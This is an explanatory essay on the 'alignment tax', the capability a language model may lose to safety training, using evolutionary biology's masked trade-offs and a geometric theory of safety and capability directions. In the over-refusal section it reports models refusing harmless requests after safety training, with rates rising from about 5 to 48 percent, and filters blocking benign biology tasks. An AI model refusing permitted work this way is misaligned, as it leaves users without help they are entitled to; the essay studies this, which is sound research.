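# Why safety training can appear free while hiding real capability costs

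## What safety training is and what it would mean for it to cost nothing

Safety training aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Most developers do it late, when the model already has most of its knowledge and skill, and they often report that it removed little or none of that skill. Such reports may be true, or they may come from comparisons that could not have revealed a loss. Evolutionary biologists have struggled for about forty years with trade-offs that don't appear in their data, and their methods apply by analogy to language models.

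### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve these predictions. In *pretraining*, the model is trained only to predict the next token in an enormous sample of text from the web. Most of the model's knowledge of facts, languages and programming comes from this stage. A pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

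*Post-training* turns the raw model into something people can use. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists example conversations, human feedback and preference data as the usual ingredients. It typically starts with *fine-tuning*, which means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, here conversations with good replies for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes replies, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. With human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to predict their choices and then scores the replies. With AI feedback, a language model is the judge. In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score a model's replies to harmful prompts on whether its reasoning assessed the danger, whether anything harmful appeared, whether reasoning and answer agreed,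 and whether the answer still offered some safe help.

In one research example, safety data was a small part of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of better material. Post-training began with 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. These conversations totaled about 4 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining data. Post-training then used 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies, 26,000 of them about safety.

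Safety training, in this recipe, consists of the 150,000 conversations and the 26,000 pairs. They teach *refusal*, which means declining a request that breaks the developer's rules, and they are mixed in with the examples that teach science, chat and following instructions. Commercial developers describe their process in less detail. Anthropic writes of its Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) only that substantial post-training followed pretraining, with the goal of an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The same stage serves both aims, which is a large part of why it is hard to measure what is lost by pursuing either.

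Developers test what a model can do by running *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, and the scorer checks the final answer. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which are run against tests. MMLU is an exam covering many subjects. A benchmark score is evidence about a wider ability, but *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, stresses that the score can improve while the ability remains uncertain.

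### Cost as a comparison with a model nobody built

The *capability cost* of safety training is the useful ability a model lacks compared with the model that the same effort would have produced without safety training. Usually nobody has built that other model. *Alignment tax*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, also defines the cost relative to building an unaligned alternative.

In practice, researchers mostly compare the model's scores before and after safety training instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the first score minus the second. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes this as the common practice and found no earlier mathematical definition of the term. The two definitions agree only if the model's score would have stayed the same without safety training, which is rarely the case during post-training.

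An invented example shows the gap. A developer has a model that scores 70 out of 100 on a mathematics benchmark, and a budget for 10,000 more training steps. It spends 2,000 of them on safety examples and 8,000 on mathematics problems. The model now scores 74. Had all 10,000 steps gone to mathematics, it would have scored 77. So the capability cost is three points, although the developer saw a rise of four:

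observed change (+4) = gain without safety training (+7) − capability cost (3)

Safety training could have lowered the final score by up to seven points without the developer seeing a fall. But suppose instead that the all-mathematics run would also have stopped at 74, because the model had little left to learn from those problems. In that case, safety training did not lower the final score. The developer's two scores are 70 and 74 in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which case is true.

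Sun and colleagues provide a real case with this shape. They gave safety training to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and mixed mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems into the same training. The average of their 14-billion-parameter model over five general benchmarks went from 73.35 to 73.84. They define the safety tax as the score before minus the score after, with any rise counting as a tax of zero, so on this average the model paid nothing. By the same rule the developer in the invented example paid nothing either. (The rise is also very small. One of the five benchmarks is AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems, and one more problem solved there adds 0.67 to the average, which is more than the whole gain. The model's MMLU score fell by about three points.)

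The training method in *SAVeR2* uses a better basis for comparison than the paper's headline definition. At each step, it compares the combined update with the update that the reasoning problems alone would have produced, which is the counterfactual for that step. In one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the MATH-500 score rose from 92.80 to 93.06 with the reasoning problems in the mix and fell to 90.60 without them. This suggests that the reasoning problems, along with the protections that depend on having them, made a difference of about two and a half points. They may have prevented a loss or masked one with new learning. Telling which would require a model trained on the reasoning problems without any safety data, and the paper's main comparison doesn't include one.

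### Four things that go by the name of cost

The example treated cost as points lost on a test. People who argue about the cost of safety training often mean other things, and a model can incur one kind of cost without the others.

*Lost ability* is the simplest kind of capability cost. The model could solve a certain type of problem before safety training and can't afterward, no matter how it is prompted. A lower benchmark score is evidence of lost ability but doesn't prove it, because a model may keep a skill and stop using it.

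When caution causes that second condition, it is called *over-refusal*, which means refusing or hedging on a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The 7-billion-parameter model of Sun and colleagues held up well in mathematics after safety training, but its average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts rose from 4.67 percent to 47.67 percent. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data brought the rate down to 22.33 percent, but also lowered the model's safety test results by about three points. Test designers choose such prompts because they resemble harmful ones, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Still, a mathematics benchmark would have missed the increase in refusals entirely, because algebra problems give a model no reason to refuse.

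Safety filters that run alongside a model help show the difference between losing an ability and withholding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two levels of safeguards; the generally available Fable version blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, including some benign ones. For the previous pair, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 except where its filters blocked a task, in which case it scored like the older Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A developer can restore a withheld ability by loosening filters this way, but that would not bring back an ability that training had erased. These filters are not safety training,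 but a user who gets a refusal cannot easily tell which of the two caused it.

Safety training can leave a model's final score intact but require *extra computation* to reach it. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, proposed measuring lost performance by how much more computation a model needs, when answering, to return to its old level. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. (Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of tasks, is given as 40 percent, but counting only the additional answers, as in the first example, gives 30.) This measure translates directly into money, and it includes computation that accuracy scores ignore. For example, Sun and colleagues train their models to reason about a prompt's safety before starting the task, even when the prompt is harmless, and the user waits and pays for that reasoning.

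The last kind is *forgone improvement*, the progress a model would have made if the effort had gone elsewhere. In the invented example, safety training took a fifth of the training steps. It might have done no damage, and the missing three points could be what those steps would have taught. A run of 8,000 mathematics steps with no safety examples would show whether this was so. A score of 74 would mean that the whole loss was forgone improvement, while a score of 77 would mean that the safety examples had interfered with the rest of the training. Staff time counts as well as computing. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. Only part of that went on safety, and nobody knows what the same staff and money would otherwise have achieved.

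### The alignment tax and three views of it

Most papers call the loss of capability from safety training the *alignment tax*, or the *safety tax* in work on reasoning models. Machine-learning papers usually trace the subject to Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, credits them with the first study of it. Askell and colleagues tested mild interventions, such as placing a long prompt of example conversations before the user's text. Their small models got worse at writing code, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better. The researchers warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

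The phrase *alignment tax* dates back to at least August 2019, when the computer scientist Paul Christiano used it in a talk cited by Wiktionary. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. This is broader than a loss of a few points on a benchmark, and closer to the counterfactual definition than most later measurements are.

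There are three main views on the size of this tax. The first is that safety training reduces capability, and more or less has to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This definition assumes the loss is inevitable, but the evidence for a loss doesn't depend on it. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models reasoning training, which made them less safe, and then safety training. The second stage restored safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two safety datasets they tried, the one that restored more safety also lowered accuracy more, as one would expect if the two compete. Their finding concerns safety training done after reasoning training, and a developer who mixes the two stages might do better.

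Others hold that safety training does reduce capability, but so slightly that it hardly matters, or that good methods can make the loss that small. Tice and colleagues added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to their pretraining data, making up about one percent of the total. On one set of test questions, their model chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, down from 45 percent. Its average performance over seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points, which they call a minimal tax. Whether a four-point loss is minimal depends on what the model is for, and a developer competing for customers might disagree that it is.

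The remaining view is that safety training helps. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, quotes an earlier finding that models under about 10 billion parameters lose capability from safety training while larger ones do not. The explanation given is that behaving well is one more skill, and large models can learn many skills without interference between them. Leike reported that human raters, on average, clearly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. But that comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole. Much of the gain must come from learning to follow instructions, which a developer with no interest in safety would also teach. Leike also noted that the result left out content restrictions and the legitimate requests a model might refuse because of them.

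So the three camps are partly answering different questions. Almost any post-training looks like it helps more than it hurts when the baseline is a raw pretrained model. It is much less clear how much capability is lost when the baseline is the same model with all of its post-training except the safety part, though the loss could still be close to zero.

Safety training can reduce a model's capability without anyone noticing, for three reasons. The models being compared may also differ in something else, such as computing power or the developer's skill, that raises both safety and capability (*correlated variation*). The tests may be too weak to detect the loss (*weak tests*). Or the models and results made public may be the ones with small losses (*selection*). Biologists encountered correlated variation early, when they found that the animals that put the most into breeding often also lived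 longest.

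## How evolutionary biology explains trade-offs that do not show

*Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth, 2024) reports an experiment on burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal. Each parent had one mouse carcass and 15 larvae. The beetles that stayed with their broods longer also tended to live longer afterward. Biologists had expected the hardest-working parents to die soonest, because an animal cannot spend the same energy on both raising young and staying alive.

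### Houses and cars

The usual explanation comes from the biologists A. J. van Noordwijk and G. de Jong, who in 1986 compared animals to households. A family that spends more on its house has less left for its car. Yet a survey of a whole town would find expensive cars outside expensive houses, because richer families can spend more on both. Zuk, Bryant and colleagues, in *Trade-offs in Parasitology, Evolution and Behavior*, call this the car-house paradox. Every family faces the trade-off, but it doesn't show in the survey because incomes vary more than the way families divide their money.

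An animal's *acquisition* is the total resource it gathers, like income, and its *allocation* is how it divides that total between uses, like a household budget. When differences in acquisition hide a real trade-off, biologists say they *mask* it. Pilakouta and colleagues interpret their beetle results this way and suggest that the devoted parents had gathered more resources before breeding. But body size was their only measure of those resources, and they inferred the difference mainly from the direction of the correlation.

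### The model in symbols

An organism acquires a total amount of resources, *A*, and gives a share *B* to one trait, leaving 1 − *B* for the other. By analogy, *A* could stand for the computing power, data and skill that go into a language model. Safety is then *S* = *BA* and capability is *C* = (1 − *B*)*A*. The two add up to *A*, so a developer with a given total loses one unit of capability for each unit of safety it gains.

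To see what a survey of many models would find, we need the *covariance* of safety and capability. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. It equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Write E for a mean over all the models, and suppose that *A* and *B* vary independently, with means mA and mB:

Cov(S, C) = E[B(1 − B)] · E[A²] − mB(1 − mB) · mA²

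The mean of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. So E[A²] is mA² + Var(A), and E[B(1 − B)] is mB(1 − mB) − Var(B). Putting these in and canceling gives

Cov(S, C) = mB(1 − mB) · Var(A) − Var(B) · (mA² + Var(A))

Variation in the total makes the covariance more positive, and variation in the split makes it more negative. The covariance is positive, and the trade-off masked, when

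Var(A) / (mA² + Var(A)) > Var(B) / (mB(1 − mB))

Biologists often say that trade-offs are masked when individuals vary more in how many resources they acquire than in how they allocate them. This is roughly right, as long as each variance is measured relative to the size of the quantity that varies.

Invented figures show how easily this can happen. Suppose developers have 100 units of resources on average and give 10 percent of their total to safety on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the totals have a standard deviation of 30, the covariance between the amount given to safety and the remainder is 81 − 4.36 = 76.64, a correlation of about +0.77. If the totals have a standard deviation of only 3, the covariance is 0.81 − 4.00 = −3.19, a correlation of about −0.47. The sign flips at a standard deviation of about 6.7 units, so the trade-off would show only if developers'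 resources were within several percent of each other.

One developer in the unequal group has 130 units and gives 12 percent to safety, which makes 15.6 units of safety and 114.4 of capability. Another has 70 units and gives 8 percent, which makes 5.6 and 64.4. The first developer's model is both safer and more capable, but it would have had 5.2 more units of capability if its developer had also given only 8 percent. An observer who compares the two models might miss this loss and conclude that safety does not reduce capability.

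It is tempting to read a positive correlation as a sign of masking, but the same figures show why that would be a mistake. The calculation assumed that a unit of safety costs a unit of capability. One can just as well assume that it costs nothing, or that it adds a unit, and repeat the calculation with everything else unchanged:

| Effect of one unit of safety on capability | Correlation when totals vary widely (SD 30) | Correlation when totals are similar (SD 3) |
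|---|---|---|
| Costs one unit | +0.77 | −0.47 |
| No effect | +0.82 | +0.15 |
| Adds one unit | +0.86 | +0.64 |

These rows correspond to the three views of the alignment tax. When developers' resources vary widely, all three predict a strong positive correlation. Reliably distinguishing +0.77 from +0.82 would take several hundred models, as well as knowledge of the formula's other quantities, which nobody has. When resources are similar, the predictions differ widely, and even a modest sample could distinguish them.

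### Splits within splits

Comparing only developers with equal totals would not always solve the problem. *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits* (Worley, Houle and Barrett, 2003) points out that organisms often divide their resources in stages. A plant divides its energy between growth and reproduction, then divides the reproductive share between female and male organs. A plant that puts a larger share into reproduction than its neighbor can have more of both kinds of organ, even if the two plants gathered the same amount of energy. Its leaves and roots get less, which a botanist who measured only flowers would miss.

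Worley and colleagues modeled plants that divide their resources in two successive splits. When plants varied more in the first split than in the second, the two traits supplied by the second split were positively correlated, even though they competed for the same resources. Natural selection could push both traits in the same direction at first, so for some generations the population evolved as if the trade-off did not exist.

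The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of computing power. The first puts 40 into post-training and uses a quarter of that for safety, which leaves 30 for reasoning. The second puts 20 into post-training and uses a fifth of that for safety, which leaves 16 for reasoning. The first developer's model gets more safety training (10 units against 4) and more reasoning training, but less pretraining (60 units against 80). A researcher who matched the two models on total computing power would still see no conflict between safety and reasoning.

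Some evidence suggests that staged allocation matters more than differences in totals. Biologists call the simple version, with one total and two uses, the *Y model*. King, Roff and Fairbairn (2011), in *Trade-off acquisition and allocation in Gryllus firmus*, noted that researchers had rarely tested this influential model properly. *How resource acquisition influences the detection of trade-offs* (2025) describes a direct test. The researchers gave male Australian field crickets a wide range of diets, then drew samples that differed in how much the crickets' resources varied. By the formula above, trade-offs should have been weaker in the more varied samples. The crickets did show trade-offs, most clearly between immune function and the traits that matter after mating, but the strength of these trade-offs did not change systematically with the variation in resources.

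This is only one species, and a cricket on a poor diet may divide its food differently from a well-fed one, which would break the assumption that *A* and *B* are independent. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unequal resources always mask a trade-off. The masking follows from the algebra when the assumptions hold, but at least one assumption apparently failed in these crickets.

### Superfleas

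Some organisms outperform their rivals on every trait anyone has measured. The best-known are the "superfleas," water fleas that outperformed others on every measure in the setting where the biologist Ken Spitze tested them. In *Big houses, big cars, superfleas and the costs of reproduction*, Reznick, Nunney and Tessier (2000) consider them the strongest empirical challenge to the idea that reproduction always has a cost.

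If a superflea simply gathers more food than other water fleas, natural selection should spread its genes until every flea is a superflea, yet other kinds still exist. Superfleas may have a disadvantage elsewhere, such as doing badly when food is scarce. But it is easy to invent a disadvantage for any organism that seems not to have one, and that explanation is worth little until someone finds evidence for it. Reznick and colleagues complain that biologists in their own field readily assumed that reproduction involves a trade-off because early theories of how organisms schedule their lives depended on it. Researchers who define the safety tax as an inevitable loss similarly risk assuming a trade-off they have not shown to exist.

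### Masked or missing?

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, looked for trade-offs within animal species and found little sign of them.

Haave Audet (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Among-Individual Variation in Behaviour in Animal Populations*, collected 760 estimates, from 194 studies, of how an animal's behavior relates to its survival or breeding success. The idea was that a trait such as boldness might help an animal breed but shorten its life, so behaviors that go with more offspring should go with lower survival. In 63 cases, the same behavior had both estimates. Their correlation was +0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.58), so behaviors that went with more offspring tended to go with better survival too. In a smaller set of 18 pairs that isolated the lasting differences between individuals, the correlation was +0.21, but the interval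 of −0.29 to 0.61 was too wide to rule out a moderate trade-off.

Haave Audet concluded that differences in acquisition drive the pattern, but one result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of that explanation. If differences between rich and poor individuals mask the trade-off, it should reappear when researchers follow a single animal through good and bad years. Haave Audet could not test this directly for survival, since an animal dies only once, and used the 63 pairs as a stand-in because estimates of that type had closely matched within-animal estimates elsewhere in the data. The pairs showed no trade-off. Perhaps an animal's own food supply or experience changes over time, and a good year improves both its breeding and its chances of survival. Before-and-after tests of a language model can mislead in the same way.

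Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023), in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?*, tried to exclude the effects of luck and circumstance by looking at genes. A *genetic correlation* measures how far the genes that increase one trait also increase another, and researchers estimate it by comparing relatives or cloned lines. An animal born near plenty of food does not pass that luck on genetically, so this kind of luck should not mask trade-offs in genetic correlations. Chang and colleagues gathered 1,356 genetic correlations from studies published since 1995. The 543 that involved survival averaged +0.19 (0.06 to 0.31), although theory predicted a negative correlation. The other 813, between traits such as growth, body size and fertility, averaged +0.11 (−0.13 to 0.34), indistinguishable from zero.

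Results vary widely around these averages. The researchers estimate that a new study of survival and another trait could plausibly find anything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. When they allowed for the possibility that small studies overestimate the correlation, the average for survival also fell to +0.11, with an interval that includes zero. So their data are better evidence against a general, strong trade-off than for a general positive relationship.

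Researchers still dispute whether the trade-offs are masked or missing, and Chang and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Genes can also mask a trade-off, because some animals inherit a better ability to find food. Many more genes probably affect how much food an animal acquires than how it divides that food between two particular traits. Most of the survival estimates also came from laboratories, where animals usually get as much food as they want, and Chang and colleagues left out studies of starving animals to avoid measuring mere reactions to stress. These conditions would hide a trade-off over food. But a trade-off that rarely limits a well-fed animal may not matter much to it.

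The most useful evidence comes from birds, because researchers can change how many chicks a bird has to raise. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, compared 58 results from experiments of this kind with 20 results from birds left alone. Among birds left alone, an increase in clutch size equal to the species' average clutch went with about 47 percent better odds of surviving to the next year. When experimenters added the same number of chicks, the parents' odds fell by about 24 percent. These opposite effects are what we would expect from masking, in which raising more chicks lowers a parent's odds of survival, but the birds that choose to lay more eggs are the ones able to withstand the extra work.

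Small clutches may also be linked to death because a bird in its last year of life is already failing and so lays fewer eggs, even if healthy birds don't differ in quality. In addition, only ten species appeared in both sets of studies, although Winder and colleagues filled some of the gaps with close relatives. Even so, the experimental half of the result doesn't depend on why some birds lay more eggs than others.

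Winder and colleagues found a cost, but their title means that it is too small to limit how many eggs birds lay. They calculated lifetime breeding success for hypothetical birds that raised extra chicks every year. At their average estimate, each extra chick lowered the parent's odds of survival by about 5 percent, and the additional young generally outweighed the earlier deaths. The cost became serious only when parents had to raise far more chicks than is normal for their species. But the conclusion depends on the estimate. At 14 percent per chick, roughly the upper limit of their confidence interval, extra chicks reduced lifetime success in almost every case.

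A trade-off can therefore be both masked and small. Showing that a survey could not detect a trade-off doesn't establish its size, so people who suspect that safety training causes a hidden capability loss need to show separately that tests could miss the loss and how large it is.

### What each design can establish

Biologists look for trade-offs in four main ways, usually ranked from weakest to strongest as correlations, manipulations, genetic comparisons and selection experiments. *Mechanisms underlying reproductive trade-offs* (Edward and Chapman, 2011) reviews the strengths and weaknesses of each.

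Correlations measured in organisms as they are can establish that two traits go together in a particular population. That is enough for some predictions, but it is weak evidence of cause. Masking can hide a real trade-off from correlations, as it can among decathletes, where the best tend to be good at most events. Correlations can also suggest a trade-off where none exists. Garland, Downs and Ives, in *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, generated three sets of unrelated random numbers and converted them into shares of a total. Because shares have to add up to one, a high value for one lowers the others, and the converted numbers appear to trade off. Comparing the proportions of training data devoted to safety and to mathematics would produce the same artifact. Garland and colleagues use "trade-off" to mean that one trait cannot increase without a decrease in another, whereas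 a correlation shows only that it does not.

*Manipulations* change one thing and leave other differences to chance. In an experiment described by Zuk and colleagues, Richner and colleagues moved newly hatched great tits between nests so that some parents had more chicks to feed. Fathers with enlarged broods brought more food, and their rate of malaria infection was more than double that of other fathers. In ordinary field data, however, heavily infected birds usually have fewer young. Because the experimenters decided which parents got extra chicks, they could attribute the infections to the extra work, but they could not tell whether that work weakened the birds' defenses or exposed them to more mosquitoes.

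A manipulation can mislead researchers if it is too large, since a trade-off that appears with five extra chicks may not exist with one. It can also miss a trade-off that appears only in a harsher environment. The nearest equivalent in AI is to train the same model with and without safety data. The amount matters here too, because an experiment that uses far more refusal examples than a developer normally would might do damage that ordinary safety training does not.

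*Genetic comparisons* test whether a trade-off has a genetic basis. Some are manipulations of DNA, in which researchers disable or boost a single gene, or compare bacteria with and without a resistance gene. Others estimate genetic correlations among relatives, as in the studies that Chang and colleagues pooled. These correlations can help show whether a population could evolve more of both traits, which moving chicks between nests cannot. But they are still correlations, and inherited differences in resource acquisition can mask a trade-off in them. Edward and Chapman add that genetic differences in reproduction are usually smaller than the differences experimenters can create, so a genetic study may have less power to detect a trade-off.

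In *selection experiments*, researchers breed from the individuals with the most of one trait in each generation and track how other traits change. Edward and Chapman cite a classic 1981 experiment in which Rose and Charlesworth bred fruit flies only from older parents. Over the generations, the flies laid fewer eggs early in life. Selection can also uncover a trade-off that was masked at the start, and in some experiments a genetic correlation has changed from positive to negative during selection. In the simulations of Worley and colleagues, selecting on one trait exposed the hidden trade-off when the early and later splits varied by similar amounts. They call the method "powerful, but not foolproof," because a highly variable early split can still hide trade-offs at later splits.

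This ranking suits biologists who want to know how a population will evolve. A developer wants to know what safety training does to a particular model, so a good manipulation experiment should rank first. The closest equivalent to a selection experiment would be to make many versions of a model, keep the one that scores best on safety, build the next round from it, and see whether capability falls behind. This would help show where a development process is heading, but it would not isolate the effect of safety training, because the versions can differ in many other ways. Edward and Chapman put the most trust in conclusions that several designs support, which seems sensible here too.

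### How far the analogy goes

In the algebra, *A* can stand for resources other than food. Developers differ greatly in computing power, data and skill, and a developer with plenty of all three can both build a stronger model and do more safety work. Computing time and staff hours are also limited and have to be divided between the two. The algebra therefore fits well when safety work uses resources that could have improved the model's capabilities.

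It fits the set of publicly released models less well. Ecologists try to sample a population fairly, or at least to know how their sample is skewed. A released model has already passed its developer's checks on both safety and capability, and the developer may have discarded versions that did badly on either. Many models also descend from the same few pretrained ones. Biologists correct for shared ancestry when they compare species, and a comparison of language models that ignored it would count the same evidence several times. There is also little reason to think that developers choose the safety share independently of the total. Those with the most capable models may spend a larger share on safety because their models could do more harm, or a smaller share because they are competing with other developers.

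Natural selection has also had millions of years to improve water fleas, so one would expect it to have already made most of the improvements that involve no trade-off. That is why a superflea is surprising. Language models are only a few years old, and developers still find methods that make them better in several ways at once. A new model that is safer and more capable than the last one is therefore not surprising, and it neither suggests nor rules out a hidden trade-off elsewhere.

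A developer can save a copy of an AI model and train it twice from the same point, which removes differences in acquisition. Biologists cannot make the same comparison with a great tit, because they cannot give one bird both a large brood and a small brood in the same spring. For developers, the main obstacle is the expense of doing this with the largest models.

The deepest problem is that the budget may not be fixed. The Y model produces a trade-off because it defines safety and capability as adding up to *A*. Garland and colleagues note that a limited resource forces a trade-off only if the organism uses all of it. A day-active animal near the equator has about 12 hours of light, but if it can meet its needs in six, it can forage longer without giving up anything else. A language model might likewise have room to learn refusals without losing any mathematical ability, and a developer can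 add training steps for safety instead of taking them from another subject. A single example may even improve both safety and capability if it shows the model how to follow a complicated instruction carefully.

Trade-offs can also arise when resources are not limited. Garland and colleagues list *functional conflicts* as a separate kind of trade-off, in which a feature that helps with one task interferes with another. A limb with the leverage to push powerfully moves more slowly, and extra food would not change that. If safety training interferes with a skill in this way, a developer with more money cannot remove the interference just by training for longer. Whether safety training interferes depends on how the model represents safety and skill internally, and on how much the two overlap.

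## Whether a cost must exist: the geometry of safety and capability inside a model

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and revises that list at every layer. The list is a *vector*, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space. The best-known example is refusal. Researchers found a direction that changed whether a model refused when they added it to the model's vectors or removed it from them.

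Young builds a theory of the alignment tax on this assumption. In the theory, safety has one direction and each capability has its own. Whether safety training must reduce a capability depends on the angle between that capability's direction and the safety direction.

### The most safety a model can gain

Safety training shifts the model's vectors. The theory follows one average shift at one layer and limits its length to a *perturbation budget*, *B*. Real training often has a similar limit, because developers penalize a model for straying too far from its earlier behavior. The safety gain, ΔS, is the distance the shift covers in the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is the distance it covers in the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the greatest possible safety gain for a given capability change is

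ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

The first term is the change in safety that comes from the capability change itself. When the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, cos α is positive, so a gain in capability also adds some safety. The square root is the budget left for movement at right angles to the capability direction, by Pythagoras's theorem. Only a fraction of that movement, sin α, contributes to safety.

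If the developer requires capability to stay unchanged, ΔC is zero and the formula reduces to B sin α. At an angle of 80 degrees, the developer still gets 98 percent of the safety that the same budget would produce without this restriction, and at 45 degrees, 71 percent.

The *tax rate*, τ, summarizes the overlap. For a single capability, it equals cos²α, which is about 0.03 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at 45 degrees. The safety available at constant capability is B√(1 − τ).

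With several capabilities, τ measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that all the capability directions span together. Rates for single capabilities can therefore be misleading. For example, if safety points north on a flat map, one capability points east, and another points 10 degrees north of east, the separate tax rates are 0 and 0.03. But any movement on the map changes at least one of the capabilities, so the joint rate is 1 and the developer can't gain any safety while leaving both unchanged. Young notes that the joint rate can be lower than the sum of the separate rates, and this example shows that it can also be much higher. This is less likely in thousands of dimensions, but a developer who wants to protect many similar skills should calculate the joint rate.

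### The missing sign

Because τ is a square, it is the same at 80 degrees as at 100 degrees, even though the effects on capability are opposite. The last column of the table below gives the capability change, B cos α, when the developer uses the whole budget on safety and ignores capability.

| Angle | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Capability change at greatest safety |
|---|---|---|---|
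| 0° | 1 | 0 | +100% of B |
| 45° | 0.50 | 71% of B | +71% of B |
| 80° | 0.03 | 98% of B | +17% of B |
| 90° | 0 | 100% of B | 0 |
| 100° | 0.03 | 98% of B | −17% of B |
| 135° | 0.50 | 71% of B | −71% of B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −100% of B |

At zero degrees the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The one-for-one loss happens at 180 degrees, where τ is also 1. Yet Young calls the trade-off at zero degrees "linear and unavoidable" and writes that at τ = 1 any safety gain requires a capability loss. Young recognizes elsewhere that capability gains can add to safety, and calls this a negative tax, but a negative tax and a positive one can have the same τ.

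τ measures how tightly safety and capability are coupled. In this theory, coupling lowers capability only if the safety and capability directions are more than 90 degrees apart. If they are less than 90 degrees apart, holding capability fixed reduces the safety gain. At 45 degrees, a developer who holds capability fixed to protect it loses 29 percent of the possible safety gain, as well as the capability gain that would have come with it.

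The table also shows that when safety and capability are only mildly opposed, a developer can avoid losing capability by giving up a little safety. At 100 degrees, achieving the greatest possible safety loses capability worth 17 percent of the budget, but accepting 98 percent of that safety avoids the loss entirely.

Some researchers use measures that keep the sign. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) compares the *gradients* for safety and general ability, which are the directions in which a model's parameters would move to improve each. Its conflict score is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 0 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposed. Angles of 80 and 100 degrees score 0.41 and 0.59, although τ is the same for both. The paper calculates the score separately for each *attention head*,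 a small component that moves information between tokens, and finds that conflict is concentrated in some parts of the model.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for safety and for a user's task pointed in opposing directions in a large fraction of training steps. But two unrelated directions would also oppose each other slightly about half the time by chance. To show a systematic conflict, researchers need to measure how strong the opposition is and whether it persists from step to step.

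### Whether larger models escape the tax

A model has to represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap a little. Young calls this overlap incidental. Other overlap is intrinsic, because the tasks have something in common, and would remain in an infinitely large model.

Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/d on average. If *m′* capabilities have only incidental overlap with safety, and their directions are random, the tax rate is roughly

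τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

where τ₀ is the intrinsic part. Take 100 unrelated capabilities and no intrinsic overlap. In a model of width 1,000, τ is about 0.10 and the developer can gain 95 percent of the possible safety without changing any of them. At width 10,000, τ is about 0.01 and the figure is 99.5 percent. However, if the wider model also has ten times as many capabilities to protect, τ stays at 0.10.

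Random overlaps are as likely to help as to harm, so a shift toward safety would slightly raise some unrelated capabilities and slightly lower others. An average over many benchmarks would hide most of these changes.

Intrinsic overlap can also make safety and capability either conflict or support each other. Young's example of an unavoidable tax is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. Training a model of any size not to manipulate might well make it less persuasive. But *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that a model has to understand that a request is harmful before it can refuse it, so a model that understands requests better could also be safer.

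### What researchers have tested

Young derived these results mathematically, without new experiments. Young lists several earlier findings that fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because any theory with a sliding scale between conflict and independence would also fit them. A better test, according to the paper, would be to measure the tax rate for each task in models of different widths. A rate that falls as width increases would indicate incidental overlap, and one that levels off would indicate intrinsic overlap. No published study appears to have done this as of early December 2026.

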